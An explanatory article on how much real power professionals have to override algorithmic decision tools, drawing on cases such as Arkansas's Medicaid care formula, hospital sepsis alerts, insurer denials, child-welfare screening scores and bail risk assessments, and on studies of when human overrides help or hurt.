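For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas set the weekly hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services merged two care programmes into one, called ARChoices, and began to set the hours with a formula. The formula sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs, and each group received a fixed number of hours.

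People could previously receive up to 48 or 56 hours a week, depending on the programme. Under the formula, most could get fewer than 40, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The plaintiffs alleged that they had lost 43% of their hours on average, as Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* records. A case summary by Midpage (2017) lists the consequences they described: going without food, staying in soiled clothing, missing treatments and being more likely to fall.

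A nurse who saw that someone needed another hour of care a day had no power to add it and could not explain the result. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the claimants, reports in its briefing *ARChoices* that nurses did not know how the formula worked. It also reports that the director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. If so, the institution was also poorly placed to oversee the formula.

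Seven recipients sued in January 2017. A judge quickly stopped the department from reassessing them and cutting their hours under the formula, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that order in November. In May 2018 the judge barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the judge did this because the public notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change in method. The ruling did not require a nurse to have any say over the hours, and the department could bring the formula back after proper notice.

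Legal Aid argued that the state could let nurses decide again in the meantime. A federal Medicaid official, George Failla, rejected this in June 2018, writing that his agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Kevin De Liban, the claimants' lawyer, replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm and that the state had given Failla a slanted account. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that, with neither the formula nor the nurses available, the department had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 overdue annual assessments. The newspaper's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* reports that a panel of legislators later backed new rules authorising the formula, although one speaker told attendees that it was not the system legislators wanted.

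The state then replaced the formula with a simpler algorithmic system. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side, states that the new system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. When no professional can change an output, an appeal is the only check left on an individual case, and it is much less useful to someone who has nobody to help her out of bed while she waits for the hearing. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) reports that the organisation told the department at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019 that the department was failing to continue benefits during appeals. In December 2022 a federal appeals court let three recipients pursue state officials personally for damages. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas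 DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that the department settled for that amount in 2023 and promised changes to prevent improper cuts.

### A nurse who needs a doctor's approval

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from June 2023, Beebe said that nurses had to follow a set protocol when the system flagged a patient and that she needed a doctor's approval to override an alert. She told the Journal that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong, so she drew the patient's blood.

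Beebe could disagree with the alert only with the help of a doctor, who might be busy and might not have seen the patient. If drawing blood takes five minutes and reaching a doctor takes fifteen, a nurse saves ten minutes by following an alert she believes is false. The patient gets an unnecessary test, and the hospital records only that the nurse complied.

The hospital has a reason for the rule, because a patient with untreated sepsis can die quickly. If it considers a missed case 50 times as bad as a needless blood test, a nurse should dismiss an alert only when she is more than 98% sure that it is false (50 divided by 51). Few people on a busy ward are that sure, and it is sensible to require a second opinion from those who believe they are. But the calculation depends on the patient. Leukaemia can itself disturb the blood counts that clinicians use as signs of infection, so a cancer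 nurse may have good grounds for near certainty that a general rule does not account for.

The burden also grows with the number of alerts. In 2023 the same hospital system introduced BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit. The sensor is worn on the chest and continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Scientific American reported in 2026 that it frequently produced alerts nurses found hard to interpret. A nurse who spent ten minutes calling a doctor about each of six doubtful alerts would lose an hour of her shift.

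### Explaining a rejection at the Home Office

The UK Home Office, which handles immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next about a migrant. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office that the tool applies business rules, which include or exclude records according to set conditions, and saves staff from searching for their next case. Training materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the scheme that gives EU citizens the right to stay.

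Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes how officials respond to these recommendations, based on documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have more time to reverse a rejection than an acceptance.

Neither rule stops an official from disagreeing, and a short explanation may take only a minute or two. But Privacy International argues that officials with targets and backlogs will find it easier to accept a recommendation. This is plausible given the design, but the group does not report how often officials accept recommendations or how often they are right to. It also opposes the government's immigration policy and had not finished reviewing the documents when it published this account. The group complained to the ICO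 about IPIC and a second tool in August 2025, according to its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. Chiusi still called IPIC opaque in *Automated Discrimination*, an October 2026 report for the Open Rights Group.

An official can face a further obstacle if the recommendation follows correctly from a false record, because the record can be hard to correct. This happened with Helios, the Home Office's border control system, which is separate from IPIC. Before October 2024, a dedicated team fixed errors in real time. Under Helios, staff had to report an error to whoever owned the original data, but the Home Office had set up no dedicated way to do so. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made the false record almost impossible to identify. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which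 could no longer make the changes.

The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) states that inaccurate information led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks. A border officer might realise that the person in front of her was not the one on the watch list and still be unable to stop the next officer from detaining him. The Home Office did not introduce a temporary reporting system for border officers until October 2025.

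### Sixty cases in a day

A target can make it hard for a professional to disagree, even if no rule mentions overrides. Suppose a reviewer has to close 60 cases in a working day of 480 minutes, which leaves eight minutes for each. If an independent assessment takes 20 minutes, she can complete at most 24 in a day, leaving no time to open the other 36.

A reviewer who wants to meet the target can't assess every case fully. If a quick look takes two minutes, she can assess 20 cases properly and glance at 40. Each full assessment takes 18 minutes longer than a glance. If she also has to spend nine minutes explaining each rejection, every two rejections use up the extra time she needs to assess one more case fully. She then has to choose between defending her judgment in the cases she has studied and studying another case.

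The organisation can truthfully say that she has authority over all 60 decisions. But she can use it based on the facts of the case in only a third of them, and she has to choose which ones before she knows where the errors are.

### Two American insurers

Health insurers in the United States employ doctors to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Two companies face lawsuits over how they combined this work with software. Many of the repeated claims about these cases come from journalists or the plaintiffs, and neither company has accepted their account.

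Cigna's system, PxDx, checks whether a patient's test or procedure is on a list of those the company considers suitable for the diagnosis. If it isn't, a doctor can sign the denial. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 100,000 hours if each denial had taken 20 minutes.

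These figures come from internal documents obtained by ProPublica, whose account of the process Cigna disputes. Cigna says PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for common procedures and operates after the patient has been treated. Patients sued in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue.

UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that margin is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average instead, an employee could give one patient an extra day only by having others leave earlier than predicted.

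The families who sued UnitedHealth that month alleged that the tool had an error rate of 90%. They based this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The reversals would be good evidence that UnitedHealth had wrongly denied care to those 18 people. They would reveal little about the 9,980 people who did not appeal, who may have had weaker cases or been too ill to file. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict only guides its staff and that medical directors make the coverage decisions.

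In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and doctors would decide. Both judges ruled only on whether claims could go forward, not on whether the insurers had done what the plaintiffs alleged.

Legislators have written the doctor's role into law. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers most older Americans, requires the private insurers that administer its plans to have someone with relevant expertise carry out a similar review. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, also requires the medical director to exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

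Arizona's additional condition matters because requiring a doctor to decide would not by itself prohibit the process ProPublica described, in which doctors signed the denials. Neither California nor Arizona sets a minimum time for a review, so an insurer could still give its doctors a target that leaves them little time to form an independent view.

### Who gets the blame

Even a reviewer with enough time has a personal reason to accept doubtful outputs. If she overrides a correct output, the record shows that the mistake was hers, but if she accepts a wrong one, she shares the blame with the system's developer and the managers who bought it. The EDPS warns that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it proves correct.

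If a professional gets into more trouble for wrongly overriding a system than for wrongly accepting its output, that difference can outweigh a good deal of evidence. Suppose that a wrong override brings a caseworker ten units of trouble with her manager, and a wrong acceptance brings her one. If she is 60% sure that the system is wrong about a claim, she can expect 0.4 × 10 = 4 units of trouble from overriding it and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from accepting it. She would protect herself by accepting an output that she believes is probably wrong.

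If a wrong override harms her by *B* and a wrong acceptance harms her by *A*, overriding is in her interest only when her confidence that the system is wrong exceeds *B*/(*A* + *B*), which is about 91% here. If both mistakes harmed her equally, the threshold would be 50%. Many professionals care enough about the people in their files to accept some risk to themselves, but an organisation with such incentives penalises them for it.

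Accepting an output does not always protect a reviewer, however. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for the failure of a complex automated system can fall on the nearest human, who had only limited control over it. She compares this person, who protects the system by absorbing the blame, to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

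One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light in the control room seemed to show that the valve was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and made the serious mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling. Much of the early blame fell on them, although someone else had designed the light.

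Elish's argument and the idea that a professional risks little by accepting a wrong decision can both be true, because they apply at different times. On an ordinary day nobody examines the automated decisions a caseworker accepts, while a manager may ask about those she overrides. After a scandal, investigators look for whoever approved the decision and find her name. She may worry more about the manager she sees every day than about an inquiry that will probably never happen. If it does happen, the organisation can point out that she had full authority to disagree.

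### Humanwashing

An organisation can also benefit from the human's presence before anything goes wrong. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to companies and commentators using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. They compare this to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its concern for the environment while keeping quiet about its pollution. Even a literally true claim is humanwashing if it suggests a protection that the person does not provide.

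They think the problem begins with the metaphor of the loop. Engineers took the term from remotely controlled machines, in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back. A person who joins that circuit can steer the machine. But in everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping her informed, usually without expecting her to do anything. Someone who hears that a bank has a human in the loop may imagine that a person controls the system when that person only receives the results.

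Wilson and colleagues argue that deployed decision systems generally contain no loop, because a decision does not normally feed back to the sources of the information behind it. This goes too far, because information does return to the system if the benefits agency collects caseworkers' reasons for overriding and uses them to correct its scoring rule. But an agency that files those reasons unread has no such return path, so it is useful to check what happens to them before accepting the agency's description of itself.

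The paper suggests asking what effect the human is supposed to have on decisions and what evidence supports it. Where the human has no evident effect, it considers humanwashing likely. That standard could be unfair to a conscientious reviewer of a very accurate system, who would rarely have reason to change anything. Her employer would do better to ask what she would have needed to do to change a decision, and whether she had the time. The paper does not measure how common humanwashing is, but its authors plan surveys and fieldwork among people whose jobs supposedly place them in the loop.

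### Saving an override for later

If each disagreement uses up time or a manager's patience, a professional has to consider whether a given case is worth it. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats this choice as a budgeting problem. A caseworker makes *T* decisions in a period and can override the default in at most *K* of them. In each decision, two households compete for one place in a housing programme, and the default gives it to the household in greater need. She can override the default if the other household would benefit more, and the gain is the difference between the two benefits.

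She should override when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. In the paper's notation, *V*(τ, *k*) is the total welfare she can expect with τ decisions and *k* overrides left, and the threshold is:

*V*(τ − 1, *k*) − *V*(τ − 1, *k* − 1)

The first term is what she can expect from the remaining decisions if she saves the override, and the second is what she can expect if she uses it. The threshold is lower when she has more overrides left. It also falls as the end of the period approaches, because an unused override has no value once the period ends.

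Suppose a caseworker has two decisions left to make and can override only one of them. If an override would gain nothing in half of all cases and 10 units in the other half, saving it for the second decision is worth 5 units on average, so she should override in the first decision if that would gain 10. Now suppose an override would gain nothing in 50% of cases, 1 unit in 45% and 91 units in 5%. Saving it is still worth 5 units on average, so she should override in the first decision only for a gain of 91. Her chance of overriding in that decision falls from 50% to 5%.

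The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this rate depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not its scale. If every gain in the example were 100 times as large, the value of waiting would grow by the same factor and she would make the same choices. Higher stakes alone are therefore no reason to override more often. The reason to wait is the chance that a later case will matter far more than this one. A caseworker who might meet a family in immediate danger next week should save an override for them. If her cases all matter about equally, she gains little by waiting.

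The caseworker may refuse a worthwhile override early in the period and grant a less worthwhile one on the last day because she still has overrides left. Two households with the same circumstances can therefore get different results because their cases came up on different dates.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 features of each household to reconstruct the usual pattern of placements, and counted departures from it as overrides.

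When the usual pattern pointed to transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter instead if more people had left transitional housing in the previous week. An increase of 4.4 exits (one standard deviation) was associated with 19% lower odds of a shelter placement in these cases. The odds of any departure from the usual pattern were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

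The finding about free places fits the model, but the paper acknowledges that it also fits the simpler idea that people are more generous when they have more to give. The Monday result is weaker support, partly because households that waited over the weekend may have been in worse shape and needed different treatment. Also, in the paper's simulations with two decisions and one override, only one of the distributions tested makes the caseworker override more often in the first decision than in the second, and the difference is slight, about 34.5% against 32.8%.

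Few offices set a formal limit on overrides, and a caseworker cannot measure the gain from one as precisely as the model assumes. But if a manager at the benefits agency calls in anyone who overrides more than ten recommendations a month, caseworkers will soon learn that ten is their limit. In the model, a caseworker who has reached her limit follows the default. An agency that sees no overrides in the last week of the month therefore should not conclude that the system's recommendations were correct that week.

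### What the friction is for

When the caseworker in this model uses an override to give the place to the household that would benefit more, the household in greater need goes without. She may be right, but the needier family can reasonably ask why she departed from the published rule, and a written reason would give them something to contest.

Failla's objection to nurses' discretion in Arkansas raises the same concern. Two nurses might give people with similar needs 30 and 50 hours a week, and the person with 30 would have little way of knowing. Officials have a duty to treat like cases alike as well as to consider individual circumstances. The Dutch official who refused a student grant because the applicant had arrived by car would have found it harder to refuse if he'd had to write down his reason and show it to a colleague first. Arkansas, however, removed nurses' judgment altogether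 rather than just requiring them to justify unusual awards. People whose needs the questions failed to capture lost hours, along with any who had received too many.

Adding work to overrides does not reliably discourage the bad ones in particular. A prejudiced official may be willing to write three paragraphs about why a claimant seems dishonest, while an overworked one may let a doubtful refusal stand because she has 40 cases left. Requiring reasons only when someone rejects an output also leaves biased acceptances unexplained. Requiring them for acceptances too would treat both more evenly, but it would take time from every case and could produce a lot of copied text.

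Friction reduces total errors only if it prevents more mistaken overrides than correct ones. In the earlier example, the benefits agency ended up with 58.5 errors when its caseworkers corrected 20 wrong refusals and overturned 28.5 right ones. A form that halves both kinds of override reduces that total to 54.25. But if the caseworkers overturn only 9.5 right refusals, the same form raises the total from 39.5 to 44.75. Managers who know only that overrides have halved cannot tell whether the form has reduced errors or increased them.

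## How often professionals disagree, and whether they are right

Some systems are known for how rarely their users override them. They include the algorithm that profiled unemployed people in Poland; RisCanvi, which prison staff in Catalonia use to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend; and VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the danger to a victim of domestic violence. Defenders of such a system can present a low override rate as proof of accuracy, and critics as proof of rubber-stamping.

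The rate alone supports neither claim. If the system's error rate is again *e*, and reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors and spoil a share *f* of its right outputs, the override rate is:

*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose two offices each override 2% of outputs. In the first, the system is wrong in 2% of cases, and reviewers correct 90% of its errors but make 0.2% of its correct outputs wrong, so about 0.4% of cases are wrong after review. In the second, the system is wrong in 20% of cases and reviewers choose at random which outputs to override. This leaves 21.2% of cases wrong, compared with 20% without review. In Poland, where some managers discouraged overrides, the override rate could have been low no matter how poor the profiles were.

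An override rate can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In St. Louis, for example, Pokharel and colleagues linked caseworkers' choices to the number of available places. A recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

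To learn whether overrides are right, researchers need a standard other than the system's own output. Such a standard is hard to find because the decision often determines which outcomes they can observe. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and field studies differ mainly in how they deal with it.

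### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help its child welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool used administrative records to predict whether a child would be removed from home or reported again, and gave each report a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the screen marked an investigation as mandatory. A worker could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

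The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports and left out those that the law required the county to investigate.

Workers declined to investigate 34% of the reports marked as mandatory, and 43% of those marked by mistake. They responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate a report that should have been marked as mandatory whatever score they saw, even if the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

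The workers did use the tool. They investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a mandatory mark, up from 58% of similar reports before the county introduced it, while their overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But they were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Outside the highest group, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. Judges in Maryland also seem to have resisted errors in one direction better than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which the judges received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh ones, but were more likely to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

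The corrected score is a weak standard for judging the workers, since it is only what the tool would have predicted without the fault. The researchers also checked whether the social worker who visited the family had opened a case. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the social worker had opened a case in more than half of those whose score was too low and in 15% of the others. This is better evidence because the social worker had met the family. But it exists only for reports that the workers chose to investigate, so it can't show how many children they wrongly left without a visit.

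The recalculated scores also reflected some information that had changed since the decision, such as which adult was the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation led to a change that raised the score, the report could look underestimated because workers had investigated it. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes mattered much less than the zeros.

They offer several reasons why the workers resisted the faulty scores. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, which still held the correct information. They had also done the job for years without a score, so they knew how to read those records. People hired after the tool arrived might not do as well. The screen showed only the score, with no explanation. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged workers from opening the records.

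### What hotline workers knew

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied race in the same county in 2022. They found that the tool's predictions would have led to racially biased decisions and that workers reduced the bias by overriding some of the predictions, according to Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, quotes Cheng and colleagues' explanation that the workers made "holistic risk assessments" and adjusted for the tool's limitations.

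De-Arteaga and colleagues had compared investigation rates before and after the tool was introduced, and found that they fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. The findings are compatible, since workers could have kept the tool from widening the racial gap without doing much to close the existing one. But a smaller gap does not mean that workers investigated the right children. Declining to investigate a Black child who was in danger would shrink the gap and leave the child worse off.

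Anna Kawakami's team, also in 2022, found that the workers knew much less about the tool than about the families. Saxena and Guha report that the workers received very little information about how it worked and considered it unreliable because its scores behaved unexpectedly. The workers made a collaborative game of trying to learn more about it. A worker who doesn't know whether a score already reflects a father's old conviction may count the conviction twice when she combines the score with her own knowledge.

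The county has since fixed the fault that returned zeros. Oregon dropped its predictive tool for child welfare in June 2022, after Los Angeles County and Illinois had shut down theirs. But Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of Allegheny's tool, went on to build a similar one with colleagues for a county in Colorado, where it was tested in a randomised trial.

### A trial that used hospital records

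In the Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which families to visit. One member looks up records while another takes notes, and they have only minutes for each family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of 4,681 cases in which the teams could consult the tool only for randomly chosen families. The tool gave a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The teams did not have to consult the score, but they did so in at least 73% of decisions.

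The researchers measured success by hospital admissions for conditions commonly associated with maltreatment. This is a stronger standard than a corrected score or a social worker's decision to open a case, because neither the tool nor the child protection agency produces the hospital's records. But it misses harm that never leads to a hospital admission. Children had 21% fewer admissions for injuries when teams had access to the tool, although the teams investigated the same overall share of families with or without it.

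The teams did not achieve this by following the scores. Access to the tool did not increase investigations of children with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered what an investigation could change, while the score predicted only how much risk there was. For example, a child might have a high score because of events years ago that the agency has already dealt with. Another child might have a moderate score even though a violent adult moved in last week, and a visit could help that child more.

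The teams' notes fit this explanation. With the tool, the teams seem to have paid more attention to family structure and to recent changes in light of the family's history. The gains were concentrated in complex cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty. The score may have let them spend less time searching old records and more time on the new allegation.

For legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include a group of families for whom the tool alone decided. The researchers instead estimated limits on how well the tool could have done alone, and concluded that workers using it probably did better. The evidence for this is weaker than for the hospital result because nobody observed the tool deciding alone. The trial also found that workers with the tool investigated fewer Black children with low scores, without a detectable increase in harm. However, Black children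 made up only 4% of the sample.

### Bail judges who do worse than the score

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States also had wide freedom to disagree with an algorithm, but most of them used that freedom badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) examined 37,855 decisions by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

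The law gave these judges the narrow task of releasing most defendants while minimising misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. Angelova and colleagues could therefore judge an override by whether it served that purpose.

They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, since a judge who jails more people will see less misconduct however poorly she chooses them. Let *M* be the rate of misconduct among the defendants a judge releases, and *M*ₛ the rate if she had released the same number of people in order of their scores, lowest first. The effect of her discretion is:

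Δ*M* = *M* − *M*ₛ

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 (20%) commit misconduct. Suppose also that if she had released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, only 14 would have done so. Then *M*ₛ is 17.5%, and her discretion has raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

She may have detained some of those 80 low-scoring defendants, and nobody knows how anyone she detained would have behaved if released. But the city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used those defendants' behaviour to estimate what would have happened if every defendant below that score had gone free.

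On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

The successful and unsuccessful judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have told them apart. The two groups also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, although the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

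The successful and unsuccessful judges differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm left out. Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a report from the pretrial services agency. Besides the scores, the report could mention that a defendant was homeless, showed signs of mental illness or seemed to threaten a witness. The researchers built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the information available to the first. The successful judges did better than their imitation, which suggests that the additional details helped them, but the unsuccessful judges did worse than theirs, so such details seem to have made their decisions less consistent.

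The unsuccessful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors that predicted a lot. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance than the successful judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

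The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes the evidence about what distinguishes the better judges as suggestive, because there were only 62 judges. Angelova and colleagues add that their estimates are too imprecise to measure any one judge's performance reliably. The city could not let the best six judges override the algorithm and make the other 56 follow it, because it would not know which six to choose.

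### A judge who did better in Dane County

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history that predicts whether a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Further rules turned the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the defendant without a deposit. The judge saw the assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases.

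Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The judge's decision differed from the formula's recommendation in 30.1% of cases where the judge had not seen the recommendation and 24.5% of cases where the judge had. In about 70% of the disagreements in each group, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge released the person without a deposit.

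Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone without a deposit who then missed court or was arrested. By this standard, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's accuracy. But for two of the three outcomes, missed court dates and violent crime, always following the formula would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made.

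The contrast with the mid-Atlantic city may be partly due to the judge. Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis of this trial evaluated only one judge, who could have been as good as the best tenth of judges in the other study.

The researchers also used different comparisons. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. About 18% of defendants missed a court date. If 18 in 100 would miss one, at least 18 of the formula's 36 recommendations for cash bail are unnecessary on that measure, compared with at least seven of the judge's 25 cash bail decisions. The formula would therefore look worse even if it ranked defendants as well as the judge did. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing each judge with an algorithm that released the same number of people.

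The Dane County result is good evidence against following the recommendations as the county designed them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis, suggested that the recommendations might be harsher than necessary. But a more lenient threshold might have removed much of the judge's advantage, so the result is weaker evidence that the judge knew more about the defendants than the formula captured.

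In January 2020, the county ended a two-and-a-half-year comparison of cases with and without the assessment and began supplying it for every eligible defendant in custody (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### Overrides that serve another purpose

The bail judges were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, but sentencing judges have several purposes, one of which can conflict with an accurate prediction.

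In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommended alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative. The score still influenced their decisions. Offenders who scored just low enough for a recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed one, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

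Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the formula gave them higher scores, but courts have long been more lenient with young people because they consider them less culpable. After Virginia adopted the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to that of older defendants, and the length of their sentences rose by 12%. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that these relative increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation.

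Many of these departures were mistakes if reoffending is the only standard. If a court may also consider culpability, the judges may have been right to show leniency to a 19-year-old whom the formula correctly identified as likely to reoffend, though not because they had better information about the risk. In the 2024 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the pattern of departures suggests the judges had objectives other than the algorithm's. An agency has to decide which purposes count before it can measure whether its professionals are right.

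The same freedom let judges treat defendants unequally by race. In the Virginia courts where the score had most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a similar finding about probation recommendations for low-risk offenders. Judges disproportionately declined to offer Black defendants alternatives to incarceration, and Black offenders received jail terms that were on average a month longer than those of similar white offenders. The records do not show whether a judge refused probation because of prejudice or because of a fact that the formula left out.

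### Disagreement that no override records

Some professionals disagree with a system in ways that its override statistics don't count. They may ignore it altogether or influence its output before it appears.

Pennsylvania's courts began using the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. It adds up points for factors such as age and prior convictions, and is meant to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. They called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool. The state sentencing commission's initial analysis found that it had no effect on sentencing.

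Pruss attributes this more to how the state designed and introduced the tool than to judges' distrust of algorithms. The commission received over 100 mostly hostile public comments and removed the most controversial parts one by one. In the final version, judges don't see the score. If it is low or high, a small box displays "Additional Information", meaning the judge should consider ordering a report on the defendant's background. Otherwise, the box displays "NA". Counties already had very different habits about ordering such reports, and judges did not reliably receive information about the tool.

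An override rate would be meaningless here because judges could seem to follow or override the tool without looking at the box. When the box recommends getting more information, a judge who orders a report for every defendant would seem to follow the tool, and a judge who never orders one would seem to override it. Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part, and they probably knew more than most about risk assessment, so their colleagues might have paid the tool even less attention. The interviews can't show whether ignoring it led to better sentences.

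Pruss also describes earlier research on police officers and legal professionals who felt that new software threatened their discretion and could be used to monitor them. Some delayed using it, and others entered data that made its results useless.

Professionals who enter the data have a particular kind of power. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a child welfare agency that served about 900 families and used four algorithms every day. *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (Saxena, 2023) places the agency in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. Saxena and Guha, drawing on two years of observation at a child welfare agency, explain that caseworkers collect information about families and enter it into the algorithms. When the algorithms disrupt normal procedures, caseworkers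 also have to do extra work to repair the damage, with little time and under organisational pressure.

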